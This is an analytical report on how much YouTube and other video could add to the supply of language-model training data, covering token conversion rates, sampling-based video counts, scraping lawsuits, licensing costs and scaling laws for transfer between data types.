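The full range was 2 to 290 tokens. The low end came from the experiment on small pictures and from slow speech, and the high end from a tokenizer that uses 256 codes of 18 bits each. Some systems in use at the time used more, such as Meta's Chameleon, which used 1,024 tokens for a 512 × 512 image. Epoch AI left that figure out of its range because it expected tokenizers to improve. Epoch AI also compared file sizes. An hour of high-definition video takes up about 1 gigabyte, or less than 0.3 megabytes a second, while a high-resolution photograph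 takes up about 2 megabytes. That suggests a second of video holds much less information than a photograph, yet the central rate is the same for both.

These figures all measure how compactly a program can store a picture, not what a model learns from it. Epoch AI called its range "an extremely rough guess".

Epoch AI concluded that multimodal data could plausibly triple the supply of training data, but the central values give less than a doubling. Ten trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second, make 440 trillion tokens, which would raise the supply from 500 trillion tokens of text to 940 trillion in total. Tripling the supply would take about 50 tokens per image or second. Epoch AI also wrote that the extra data would allow training runs ten times larger. That fits a tripling, because the compute needed for a compute-optimal run grows with the square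 of the data, but 940 trillion tokens would allow a run only about 3.5 times larger. The tripling may reflect the simulation behind the study, where rates well above 22 pull the average up. Audio makes little difference, since Epoch AI put it at 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

For 2030, Epoch AI gave an 80% interval of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, with text, images, video and audio combined. It illustrated the high end with a worked example:

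1. The indexed web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
2. The internet has 40 trillion images and seconds of video, and each is worth 100 tokens. That adds 4 quadrillion, for a total of 6 quadrillion.
3. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
4. Filtering removes 80%, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
5. Developers train on the remainder ten times, which brings the effective total to about 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20 quadrillion.

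Two-thirds of this total comes from images and video. But the example counts all ten passes at full value, whereas Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain from repetition at five times a dataset's value. With that cap, the total would be 12 quadrillion. The low estimate of 400 trillion is only 100 trillion more than the effective tokens that Villalobos and colleagues found in text alone, so in that case images and video would add little.

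The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI's simulation assumed that the stocks of text, images and video are strongly correlated, so a run with a high value for one usually had high values for the others. Epoch AI also based its inputs partly on what it called "guesses and intuitions". The width is best read as mostly reflecting how little anyone knew about the conversion rate, rather than uncertainty about the number of videos.

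### The 2022 projection for images

An older projection is much more optimistic about images. In the 2022 version of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up the stock of vision data between 2030 and 2060. Extending the historical growth of image datasets gave a median date of 2046, with a 90% interval of 2037 to 2063. Limiting growth to what future compute could support gave 2039, with an interval of 2032 to 2050. The group had spent less time on images than on text and advised readers to treat its estimates of the vision stock as lower bounds.

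These dates are for vision models, which had used a much smaller share of the available images than language models had of the available text. The dates therefore don't show how long images could replace text. At the 2024 paper's rate of 30 tokens per image, all 10 trillion photographs would add 300 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion on the indexed web and postpone a text shortage by about six months.

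### Random samples of YouTube

YouTube doesn't publish the number of videos it hosts, but researchers can estimate it. Each video's web address contains an 11-character code, and only a tiny fraction of the quintillions of possible codes lead to a video. Researchers can try codes at random and multiply the fraction that lead to a video by the number of possible codes. With 10 quintillion codes and 14 billion videos, for example, they would find a video about once in 700 million tries.

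*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) made this practical by using YouTube's search engine, which ignores capitalization, so one query covers many codes. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes a faster variant. When a code contains a hyphen, YouTube also indexes the part before the hyphen, so a query for a short string can find every video whose code begins that way. Other researchers have questioned whether the faster variant gives a truly random sample, but the team found that its results were close to those of the slower method. A sample now takes a few hours.

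Most research on YouTube starts from searches or recommendations, so its main problem is that it finds mostly popular videos. Random sampling avoids this problem and covers only public videos, which is an advantage here because developers can't normally access private ones.

The number of videos on YouTube has risen quickly. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023) gives about 10 billion, based on data that were nearly a year old, and more than 13 billion by a slightly different method. *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube* (McGrady, 2024) updated the figure to 14 billion in February 2024. The research firm Omdia counted 29 billion at the end of 2025, according to *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

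A doubling in less than two years is consistent with YouTube's own upload figure. Going from 14 billion to 29 billion videos in that time takes about 21 million new videos a day, and YouTube reports an average of over 20 million. This doesn't prove the estimates are right, since people also delete videos and Omdia may not have counted exactly what McGrady did.

### Twice as many videos but few more hours

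For training data, the total length of video matters more than the number of videos, and it has grown much more slowly. Omdia found that Shorts, vertical videos of up to three minutes, make up over 90% of new uploads, according to IBC, a media industry organisation. If people upload 500 hours of video a minute and 20 million videos a day, the average upload would be about 130 seconds long, compared with 615 seconds in the earlier sample. Multiplying the number of uploads today by the old average would therefore overestimate the amount of new video almost fivefold.

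Three estimates of YouTube's total length are available:

| Basis | Number of videos | Average length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours a minute for ten years | not needed | not needed | 9.5 trillion seconds |
| Random sampling, as used by Epoch AI in 2024 | 14 billion | 615 seconds | 8.6 trillion seconds |
| Omdia, end of 2025 | 29 billion | about 305 seconds | 8.8 trillion seconds |

Cyprus Mail reports Omdia's total as 280,000 years of content, and dividing that by the number of videos gives the average length in the table. The three totals are within about 10% of one another, even though they were obtained very differently. This suggests that the errors in the simplest calculation largely cancel. Uploads were surely below 500 hours a minute for some of those ten years, which makes the result too high, but the calculation also leaves out everything older, which makes it too low.

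The agreement can't be exact, though. If YouTube had 8.6 trillion seconds of video in early 2024 and 8.8 trillion at the end of 2025, the 15 billion videos added in between would average only 15 seconds each, which is implausibly short even for Shorts. Adding two years of uploads at 500 hours a minute to the sampling figure gives about 10.4 trillion seconds. A reasonable range for the present total is therefore 9 to 10.5 trillion seconds. At Epoch AI's 22 tokens a second, this is equivalent to 200 to 230 trillion text tokens, less than half of the unfiltered text on the indexed web.

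Newer data thus barely change Epoch AI's estimate of YouTube, and they confirm the number of seconds that Villalobos and colleagues used for it. They don't show how much video other sites hold. Zheng and colleagues have extended their method to TikTok, where part of each video's code records the second of its upload. The researchers pick a random second and try tens of thousands of possible endings for the code, so a single sample takes months. A reliable TikTok total would be a much better basis for estimating the rest of the internet than shares of traffic. YouTube has begun to block automated queries more often, which has interrupted the team's regular updates.

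At 500 hours of uploads a minute, the total length of video on YouTube grows by about 10% a year, much more slowly than training sets, which grew 2.4-fold a year before 2025. People could record much more if they had a reason to. Villalobos and colleagues note that manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020, which could record 2 × 10^17 seconds of video in a year if they all ran constantly. That is over a thousand times their high estimate of the video online. Human writing has no comparable reserve. But most of this footage would show empty rooms and parked cars, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much useful data people could record.

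### What the videos contain

Random samples also show that typical videos differ greatly from popular ones. According to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, only 13% of sampled videos had more than 1,000 views, and almost 5% had none. The sample included homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings, slideshows of still photographs and three-second clips of ceremonies. In a subset that the team watched, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games, some without narration.

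Videos that few people watch can still be good training data. A lecture with twelve views may teach a model more than a music video with a billion. But thousands of recordings of the same game contain much the same scenes. Omdia also lists AI-generated content among the causes of YouTube's recent growth, so a rising share of new video may not show real events.

The share of videos with speech matters because speech is the part a developer can turn directly into text. Two sets of language data give a rough estimate. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) reports that at the end of 2022 about 20.1% of all videos were in English, 7.6% in Hindi and 6.2% in Spanish. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure puts the shares at 32%, 10.5% and 8% among videos whose language software could detect. If both sets describe the same sample, dividing the first by the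 second implies that software detected a language in 63% to 78% of videos.

That is only an approximate guide to speech. Detection software also responds to singing, and it can fail on noisy recordings or on speakers who switch between languages. Estimates of the English share range from 20% to 40%, depending on the program used. The figure is also a share of videos, not hours, and it predates most of the growth in Shorts. Still, it shows that YouTube is less English than the web text that developers mostly use, since about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English.

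No one has established what fraction of video is good enough to train on. If filtering kept 10% to 40% of it, as Villalobos and colleagues assume for web text, 0.9 to 3.5 trillion of Omdia's 8.8 trillion seconds would remain. At 22 tokens a second, that is equivalent to 19 to 77 trillion text tokens before any repetition, or roughly one to two training sets the size of DeepSeek V4's.

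## How much of that video developers can obtain and use

YouTube holds about 2.4 billion hours of video, most of which anyone with a browser can watch. Training on it is much harder, because a developer has to copy the files against YouTube's wishes or buy footage elsewhere, and then discard most of what it collects.

### Getting the files

YouTube doesn't offer other companies bulk downloads of its videos. Its policies also bar rival developers from training their models on its content, according to the European Commission (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*).

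The main technical barrier is the rolling cipher. Before a browser fetches a video file, it must run some of YouTube's code to unscramble part of the file's address, and YouTube keeps changing that code. Download programs such as yt-dlp get around this by imitating the browser. YouTube also blocks internet addresses that make too many requests. Creators suing Apple allege that it avoided such blocks by using virtual machines that regularly changed their internet addresses, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*.

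File size is a minor problem by comparison. A million hours of high-definition video takes up 1 petabyte, at about 1 gigabyte an hour. A connection of about 3 gigabits a second could download that in a month if YouTube allowed it.

### The advantage of owning a platform

Google owns YouTube, so these barriers don't affect it. TheWrap reported in *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’* that Google trains Gemini, its main family of models, and the video generator Veo 3 on YouTube videos, and that creators can't opt out. Google says it uses only a subset of the videos and honours specific agreements with creators and media companies, according to Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI*. That subset could still be very large, since 1% of YouTube is 24 million hours.

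In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into this arrangement. It is concerned that uploaders must let Google train on their videos without payment, while rival developers may not use them at all. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation" in a highly competitive market (Jeffrey, *EU probes Google for "illegally" scraping the web*). The Commission has no deadline and could fine Google up to 10% of its annual global revenue. Google would have less video to train on if uploaders gained the right to refuse, and other developers would have more if Google had to open YouTube to them.

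Meta and ByteDance own large video platforms too, yet YouTubers sued both in December 2025 for allegedly scraping YouTube. The cases concern Meta's Make-A-Video and ByteDance's MagicVideo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, ByteDance Hit With YouTubers’ AI Copyright Scraping Suits* (2025). Meta's 2022 paper on Make-A-Video lists clips from HD-VILA-100M, a research dataset built from YouTube videos, among the model's training data. So a company that owns a video platform may still train models on video from other platforms.

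Nvidia doesn't own a video platform comparable to YouTube. A YouTube creator sued the company in August 2024 over the data for its Cosmos video model, after an investigation by the news site 404 Media (Cole, 2024, *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*). OpenAI, which reportedly transcribed YouTube videos to get text, also faces a suit from YouTubers. It buys some footage directly from creators.

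### What the courts have decided

Most of the recent American lawsuits over YouTube video are about how developers obtained the files. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It doesn't explicitly ban circumventing a measure that only prevents copying, because Congress wanted to leave room for fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. Van der Sar (2025) explains in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers* that if YouTube's rolling cipher is an access control, a developer who bypassed it could be liable even if training on the videos would otherwise be fair use.

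Nvidia argues that YouTube's measures only prevent copying (Kim, 2026, *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*). Apple points out that the public can watch the videos without a password or payment (HotHardware, *Apple Defends Scraping YouTube Videos For AI Training In Copyright Case*). The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents music labels, answers that watching a stream is different from having access to the file behind it.

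Judges have so far mostly let claims against AI companies proceed. In April 2026 one allowed Sony's claim against the AI music generator Udio to go ahead (Whitford, 2026, *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain*). YouTubers won similar rulings against Snap in August and against ByteDance and Apple in October (TechCentral.ie). By early November a New York judge had refused to dismiss a case against the video company Runway (Lidgett, 2026, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). The cases against Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon were still pending in October.

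At this stage, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether those claims would support a case, so none of these rulings establishes that a developer broke the law. An appeals court in New York may settle the legal question first, in the RIAA's dispute with Yout, a site for downloading YouTube audio and video. The appeal was still pending in spring 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*. The decision would bind the New York courts hearing the Udio and Runway cases but not the California courts hearing most of the others.

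Developers who scrape ordinary web pages have had more success against section 1201 claims. Many sites use a robots.txt file to ask automated programs to stay away. In December 2025 a New York judge ruled in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that ignoring this file doesn't count as circumvention, as Sookman (2025) explains. In July 2026 another judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, though Google may refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. A developer who replaces web text with YouTube video may therefore take on more legal risk.

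The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. A million hours of video is about 5.9 million videos at the average length of 615 seconds from the earlier random sample. If each download counted as one act and every owner joined the case, the minimum damages would be about $1.2 billion. A real award would probably cover far fewer videos, but the possible total is large enough to influence what a company's lawyers approve.

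### Fair use and the market for footage

A developer who obtains video lawfully still needs either permission to copy it for training or a successful fair-use defence. No American court has settled whether AI training in general is fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), and the leading decisions all concern text.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use covered Anthropic's training on books but did not excuse its downloads from pirate sites. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that the copying harmed the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal.

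In the most recent appeals ruling, in September 2026, the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, had infringed copyright by training a search tool on 2,243 case summaries. One reason was harm to a developing market for licensing those summaries as training data. The court distinguished the case from those about generative AI because the tool couldn't generate new text.

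The reasoning about licensing could matter for video if other courts adopt it, because creators already sell footage to AI companies. Each sale is evidence of a market that unlicensed copying might harm, so developers who pay for some of their video and copy the rest could weaken their own fair-use defence.

### Privacy

Only a video's owners can claim copyright in it, and many people who appear in videos don't own them. A child at a birthday party or a student in a recorded Zoom meeting never agreed to YouTube's terms. The random samples described earlier contain many such recordings, and most of the sampled videos had few viewers. Uploaders may have expected only a few friends to find them.

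Developers reply that uploaders chose to make the videos public. A YouTube spokesperson also said the company had invested in "robust protections" that let creators protect their image and likeness, according to Net Influencer. These protections may help a creator get a fake version of herself removed, but they don't keep her videos out of the training data, and they do little for bystanders who don't know they were filmed. Training only on professional or licensed footage would be a stronger answer, but it would greatly reduce the supply.

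### What licensed footage costs

Some developers buy video that creators filmed but never published. In January 2025 the buyers included OpenAI, Google and the video company Moonvalley, according to people familiar with the deals cited by The Japan Times (2025). Prices ran from $1 to $4 a minute, with most ordinary footage selling for $1 to $2 and 4K, drone and 3D-animated video costing more.

At these prices, one million hours (60 million minutes) of footage would cost $60 million to $240 million. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on this footage once, at one frame a second, would take about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That computation would cost less than $1 million on chips that rent for $2 an hour and sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so licensing the footage would cost at least 60 times as much as the computation.

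Buying this footage is also an expensive way to replace text. At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 text tokens per second of video, a million hours is equivalent to 79 billion tokens. Enough video to replace a trillion tokens would cost between $760 million and $3 billion, and matching the 33 trillion tokens used to train the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would cost $25 billion to $100 billion. Few companies could afford that, and creators may not have enough unpublished footage to sell.

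These prices are nearly two years old, and developers who buy in bulk may pay less. Dan Levitt, who represents creators at the talent agency Wasserman, expected the market to stay lucrative for only a couple of years, according to PetaPixel's *AI Companies Are Paying Content Creators For Their Unpublished Videos* (2025). Prices would probably fall if courts let developers use published video for free, and rise if courts prohibited it.

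### From raw footage to training clips

Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company filtered video for pretraining. Nvidia started with about 20 million hours of raw footage, equal to 0.8% of the total length of YouTube's videos, and ended with about 100 million clips.

The first step is shot detection, in which a program splits each video at its cuts so that a clip doesn't jump from one scene to another. Nvidia discarded shots shorter than 2 seconds and divided those longer than 60. It then removed static clips, clips with erratic camera movement, and the 15% that scored lowest for visual quality. Another filter removed clips with text added over the picture, and a classifier excluded material such as video games and animation. Finally, Nvidia grouped clips with similar content and removed near-duplicates, which cut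 the data by about 30%.

The 100 million remaining clips each last between 2 and 60 seconds, so they total between 56,000 and 1.7 million hours, or 0.3% to 8% of the original footage. The quality and duplicate filters together would leave about 60%, so the other steps must have caused most of the loss.

Alibaba's *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of video generators, describes a milder first stage, in which simple checks for problems such as blur, watermarks, overexposure and too much text removed about half the data. Wan's developers then selected from the rest by content and quality of motion, so they kept at most about half.

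Filters as strict as Nvidia's would leave 7 million to 200 million hours of video if applied to all of YouTube. At 22 tokens a second, that is equivalent to 0.5 to 16 trillion text tokens. Even the top of this range is below the 19 trillion that would remain at the strictest filtering rate taken from web text.

But Nvidia was building Cosmos to predict how physical scenes change, and a developer of language models would want different footage. A recorded lecture with slides is nearly static and full of text, so Nvidia's filters would tend to reject it, although it may be among the most useful videos for teaching a model facts. The share of usable video depends on the model's purpose, so video rejected for Cosmos may still be useful for training other models.

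### AI-generated video in the supply

Newer uploads also include a growing amount of AI-generated video. The video-editing company Kapwing found in its *AI Slop Report* (2025) that 104 (21%) of the first 500 Shorts YouTube showed a new account were AI-generated. This figure reflects what YouTube recommends to one new user, which may differ considerably from what people upload.

For illustration, if 21% of new hours were AI-generated, uploads of 500 hours a minute would add about 55 million hours of synthetic video a year, or 2% of YouTube's present total. The stock would remain mostly real for many years, but the amount of real footage added each year would be about a fifth lower.

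Generated video is a poor source of evidence about the physical world because it shows a model's predictions, not real events. If a generator makes liquids pour incorrectly, a model trained on its output may learn the same mistake. Wan's developers found that generated images could make their model significantly worse even when they made up less than 10% of the image data, so they trained a classifier to remove them. Such classifiers will probably become less reliable as generators improve. Using only videos uploaded before 2023 would avoid most of the problem, but would exclude all the real footage uploaded since.

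## How to measure what a visual token is worth in text

A developer short of text needs to know what a language model learns from a picture, but the rates of 22 or 30 text tokens for an image or a second of video don't measure that. Since 2020, researchers have built several tools that come close to measuring it, though most of them measure something related instead.

### Text-equivalent value

The text-equivalent value of a visual token is the number of text tokens it can replace with text performance unchanged. Suppose a model with N parameters reaches a certain text loss after training on T text tokens. A researcher adds V visual tokens, then removes text until the loss is back where it started. If L(N, T, V) is the text loss after training on both kinds of data, and R is the number of text tokens removed, then:

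L(N, T − R, V) = L(N, T, 0)

value = R/V

If adding visual data raises the loss, the researcher has to add text to return to the original loss, so the value of a visual token is negative.

Researchers have run experiments of this kind with program code. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code can make up for cutting the text budget by up to 75%. But code is a written language, and many code files contain English comments, so we can't infer from this result how well images would replace text.

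The value of a visual token depends on how much text the model already has, so even a perfect experiment wouldn't produce a single number. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, the data term is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and the fitted values are about 411 for B and 0.28 for β. Suppose a trillion visual tokens lower the loss by 0.005. For a model with 1 trillion text tokens, the same drop would take 106 billion more text tokens, so each visual token is worth 0.11 text tokens. For a model with 10 trillion, it would take 2.15 trillion more, so each visual token is worth 2.15. In practice, the images would probably lower the loss by less for the model with more text, so the value of a visual token could rise or fall as the amount of text grows.

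A visual token's worth in text also depends on which ability the researcher tests. Visual data that barely change text loss could be worth far more when measured by accuracy on questions about how objects fit together. The experiments below show why model size and captions matter too.

### What an image and its caption have in common

The figure of about 3 text tokens per image, which Villalobos and colleagues used as their lower bound, goes back to Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a study from OpenAI. The group wanted to know how much a picture tells a model about its caption. They trained models on images followed by captions, then compared the loss on the caption after a real image with the loss after a blank one:

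shared information = caption loss with a blank image − caption loss with the real image

Both losses are totals for the whole caption, measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The difference between them estimates the mutual information, which is the information the image and caption share. It was 8 nats, so seeing the image made the correct caption about 3,000 (e^8) times more probable. The best models' loss on captions was 2.6 nats per token, so 8 nats is equivalent to about 3 tokens of caption, or two to three words.

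A model that has never seen a blank image may predict badly after one because the image is unfamiliar. The group therefore trained each model for another 10,000 steps on captions, half with images and half without. Without this step, the estimate was about twice as large.

It is also unclear which models the 8 nats describe. The paper first gives the number for models of around a billion parameters that generate images from captions, and says that these extract much more shared information than models that predict captions from images. It then uses the same number for the caption models, the largest of which had only 157 million parameters. If the number is for the image generators, the correct figure for predicting text is below 3 tokens.

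Other features of the experiment made the estimate too low for present purposes. The images were 32 × 32 pixels, about a fiftieth as many as in a 224 × 224 frame, and many of the captions had little to do with their pictures. The measured shared information also rose with the logarithm of model size, so a larger model would give a higher estimate. The estimate from a current model, using a full-size photograph and an accurate description, would almost certainly be far more than 8 nats.

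None of these corrections would turn the figure into a text-equivalent value. It measures information that an image shares with its caption, and a developer who already has the caption gains nothing by finding the same information in the picture. The developer would gain from facts that are in the picture but not in the text, or from patterns in pictures that help with other text. Henighan and colleagues measured neither, and their figure is half the basis for the rate of 30 tokens.

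The blank-vector experiment in *More Than Seeing* avoids the problem of unfamiliar blank images, but it too measured the loss on accompanying text.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, came closer to an exchange rate by measuring the benefit in units of data. They asked how much Python code a model saves by learning from ordinary text first. Some models trained on 24 billion characters of text and then went through fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller target dataset, here Python. Others of the same size trained only on Python. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional Python that a Python-only model would need to match the pretrained one:

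D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of target data, in characters of Python, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only represent the vocabulary and word positions. The exponent β describes how quickly transfer grows with model size, and α how quickly it grows with target data. The group interpreted a small α as a sign that the source and target are similar. The constant k sets the overall level of transfer. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

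Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

1. D_F^α = 300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7
2. N^β = 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774
3. D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

The pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had. The paper's illustration of the same example gives about 1,000 times, so the formula is accurate here to within a factor of about two. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only half, to 215 million characters, and the multiple falls from 475 to 72. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4.

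Dividing the 142 million characters by the 24 billion characters of pretraining text gives 0.006 characters of Python per character of text. This is the same kind of quantity as a text-equivalent value, but with text as the source and Python as the target. To get the visual version, researchers would pretrain on images or video and use text as the target. Hernandez and colleagues didn't do this. Their coefficients can't be used instead, because they measured transfer only into Python and warned that other pairs of data might not follow a power law.

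The falling multiple is discouraging for replacing text on a large scale. Transfer helped most when the model had very little of the target data, but language model developers already have tens of trillions of text tokens. When Python was plentiful, small pretrained models also ended up worse than models trained only on Python, even when they had 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size could use. This effect, called ossification, may not apply to native multimodal pretraining, which mixes visual and text data from the start.

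Web text contains some Python, so the apparent transfer they measured might have been ordinary learning from that code. To test this, they added a known amount of Python, 0.3% of the text, which should have doubled the effective data if the code already in the text explained the whole effect. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, so that code could account for only a minor part. Photographs and video frames contain signs, slides and subtitles, so a study of transfer from images to text would need a similar check to distinguish what a model learns from the visual content from what it learns by reading the text in the images.

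The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining data, which is the quantity a developer with a lot of video would want to increase. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different law, from Mikami and colleagues (2021), that includes it:

L = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the amount of target data, and the other letters are constants fitted afresh. Setting this loss equal to the loss without pretraining, where p is 1, gives the effective amount of target data:

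f_eff = f × [(G + A)/(G + A × p^−α)]^(1/β)

As p grows, the multiplier approaches a ceiling of [(G + A)/G]^(1/β). If G and A were equal and β were 0.3, the ceiling would be about 10. If images and text follow the same law, early visual tokens are worth more than later ones, and even an unlimited supply of video could extend a stock of text only up to that ceiling.

### Training on two kinds of data at once

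Pretraining on one kind of data and fine-tuning on another differs from the way many multimodal models now learn. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied mixtures instead. They trained more than 250 models on text, images, speech, code and other data, with every image converted to 1,024 discrete codes. For two kinds of data, i and j, they proposed:

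L(N, D_i, D_j) = ½[L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] − C_ij + A_ij/N^α_ij + B_ij/(|D_i| + |D_j|)^β_ij

The bracketed part adds the losses of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C_ij is the maximum benefit the two kinds of data can give each other. The last two terms represent competition for the model's parameters and for its training, and both shrink with scale. While competition exceeds C_ij, the mixed model does worse on average than the separate ones. The group called the point where competition equals C_ij the competition barrier. Beyond it, the combination has synergy, meaning the mixed model does better on average than the separate ones.

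For speech and text, the formula predicted that a model with about 28 billion parameters, trained on about 45 billion tokens, would pass the barrier with the least compute. The group trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models. They didn't run such a test for images. They fitted the formula to text mixed with captioned images but had no mixture of text with uncaptioned images, so their results can't separate the effect of pixels from that of captions.

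In their fits for single kinds of data, ten times as much data reduces the data term by 40% for text but only 26% for images. The exponents behind these figures come from one image tokenizer and one generation of models. More recent studies, described above, represented images in other ways and found quite different exponents.

A more basic limitation is that the law predicts the average of the image and text losses. It could therefore show synergy even if text made the model much better at images while its text loss stayed the same or rose. Villalobos and colleagues reasonably cited this work as evidence that other kinds of data have some synergy with text, but nobody can calculate from it how much text an image replaces.

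Later laws predict the loss on each kind of data separately. A second study from the Sorbonne and Apple group, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, adds a term for the share h_i of each kind of data in the mixture:

L = E + 1/Σ(C_i × h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

A fuller version also lets A and B vary with the mixture. The multimodal models were trained on plain text, captioned images, and web documents with images among the paragraphs. In principle, one could use this law to calculate a substitution rate by fixing the text loss, raising the share of images, and solving for the text needed. But the group used it to choose the best mixture for a given budget and did not report a substitution rate. Every mixture in the fit contained at least 10% of each kind of data, so a comparison with a text-only model would require extrapolation. As the group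 expected, more text in the mixture lowered the loss on text.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, have the most useful formula for this purpose, because it has a separate coefficient for each direction of influence. With only text and images, and no repetition, their law for text becomes:

L_text = E + A/[N × exp(c × h)]^α + B/[T × exp(v × h)]^β

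T is the number of text tokens, and h is the share of visual tokens in the mixture. A negative c means visual data take up capacity the model would have used for text. The coefficient v describes transfer from images to text, and a negative v means images make the text less effective.

In a model large enough to make the capacity term negligible, the visual data change the effective amount of text from T to T × exp(v × h). The average value of a visual token is then:

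value = T × [exp(v × h) − 1]/V

Suppose, for illustration, that v were 0.5. With 90 billion text tokens and 10 billion visual tokens, each visual token would be worth 0.46 text tokens. With 50 billion of each, it would be worth 0.28. If v were −0.5, each visual token in the first mixture would cancel 0.44 text tokens. The value of a visual token therefore depends on the mixture as well as on v, and in smaller models it also depends on the capacity term. Khandelwal and colleagues report that text and vision interfere with each other, which suggests a negative value in their experiments. Their visual data were images with captions, so the result doesn't settle the value of raw video.

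### Whether the images have captions

Ma and Narayanan (2026) write in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* that all these laws share a gap, because nobody had varied the number of images with matching text while holding the total amounts of images and text fixed. They did so in three small classification tasks. In one, a model received pictures and recordings of digits and had to produce a four-digit answer. The picture alone determined the first digit, the recording alone determined the second, and either was enough for the third. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of two numbers, one in the picture and one in the recording.

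Extra pictures and recordings that didn't belong together helped with the first three digits but never with the fourth. Matched pairs helped with the fourth, but only once the model had about 2,900 of them and had seen them often enough. In another task, answering questions about photographs, extra questions without photographs helped more when the model had more matched pairs. Adding 124,000 of these questions reduced the loss by 0.92 nats when the model had 128 pairs and by 1.20 nats when it had 4,000.

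The digit model had fewer than half a million parameters, so these thresholds don't apply to language models, though the reasoning may. A model reading plain text has no picture to combine with it, so training on images can help only by teaching it things that also apply to text, and the model needs some captioned images to connect the two. If so, raw video could be nearly worthless to a model trained without captions, but worth more to one trained on billions of them.

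### LeCun's argument from bytes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared vision and text without any of this machinery. In a post on X in March 2024, he counted the bytes that reach a child's brain through the eyes:

1. A large language model reads about 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds.
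3. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

By this count the child has seen more than 50 times as much data as the model has read. In later talks LeCun assumed 1 byte a second for each nerve fibre, a tenth of the earlier figure, and a larger model trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens of 3 bytes each. The totals for the child and the model then both come to about 10^14 bytes. The child's advantage disappeared mainly because LeCun changed his rough estimate of the rate per fibre.

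At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 text tokens a second, the child's four years of vision, or 16,000 hours, are equivalent to only 1.3 billion text tokens. Counting bytes gives a rate 30,000 times higher, because two million bytes a second, at 3 bytes per text token, is equivalent to about 670,000 text tokens a second. If bytes were a fair measure of what a language model could learn, video would end the text shortage at once, since people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 32 minutes.

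The usual objection to counting bytes is that most of them are redundant. A child sees the same rooms and faces every day, and each moment looks much like the one before. Compression shows how repetitive video can be. Uncompressed high-definition video at 24 frames a second takes up about 150 megabytes a second, while an ordinary file of the same video takes up less than 0.3. Scientific data raises the same problem. Villalobos and colleagues note that data from astronomy and genomics would come to about 10^18 tokens at face value, a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video, but most of it is repetition and noise.

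LeCun anticipated this objection in the same post. He accepted that optic nerve signals are even more redundant than text, but argued that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A model trained this way learns by predicting one part of the data from another, as language models do with the next token, and this works only if the parts are related. A model can learn nothing from a file of random bits because the bits have no redundancy.

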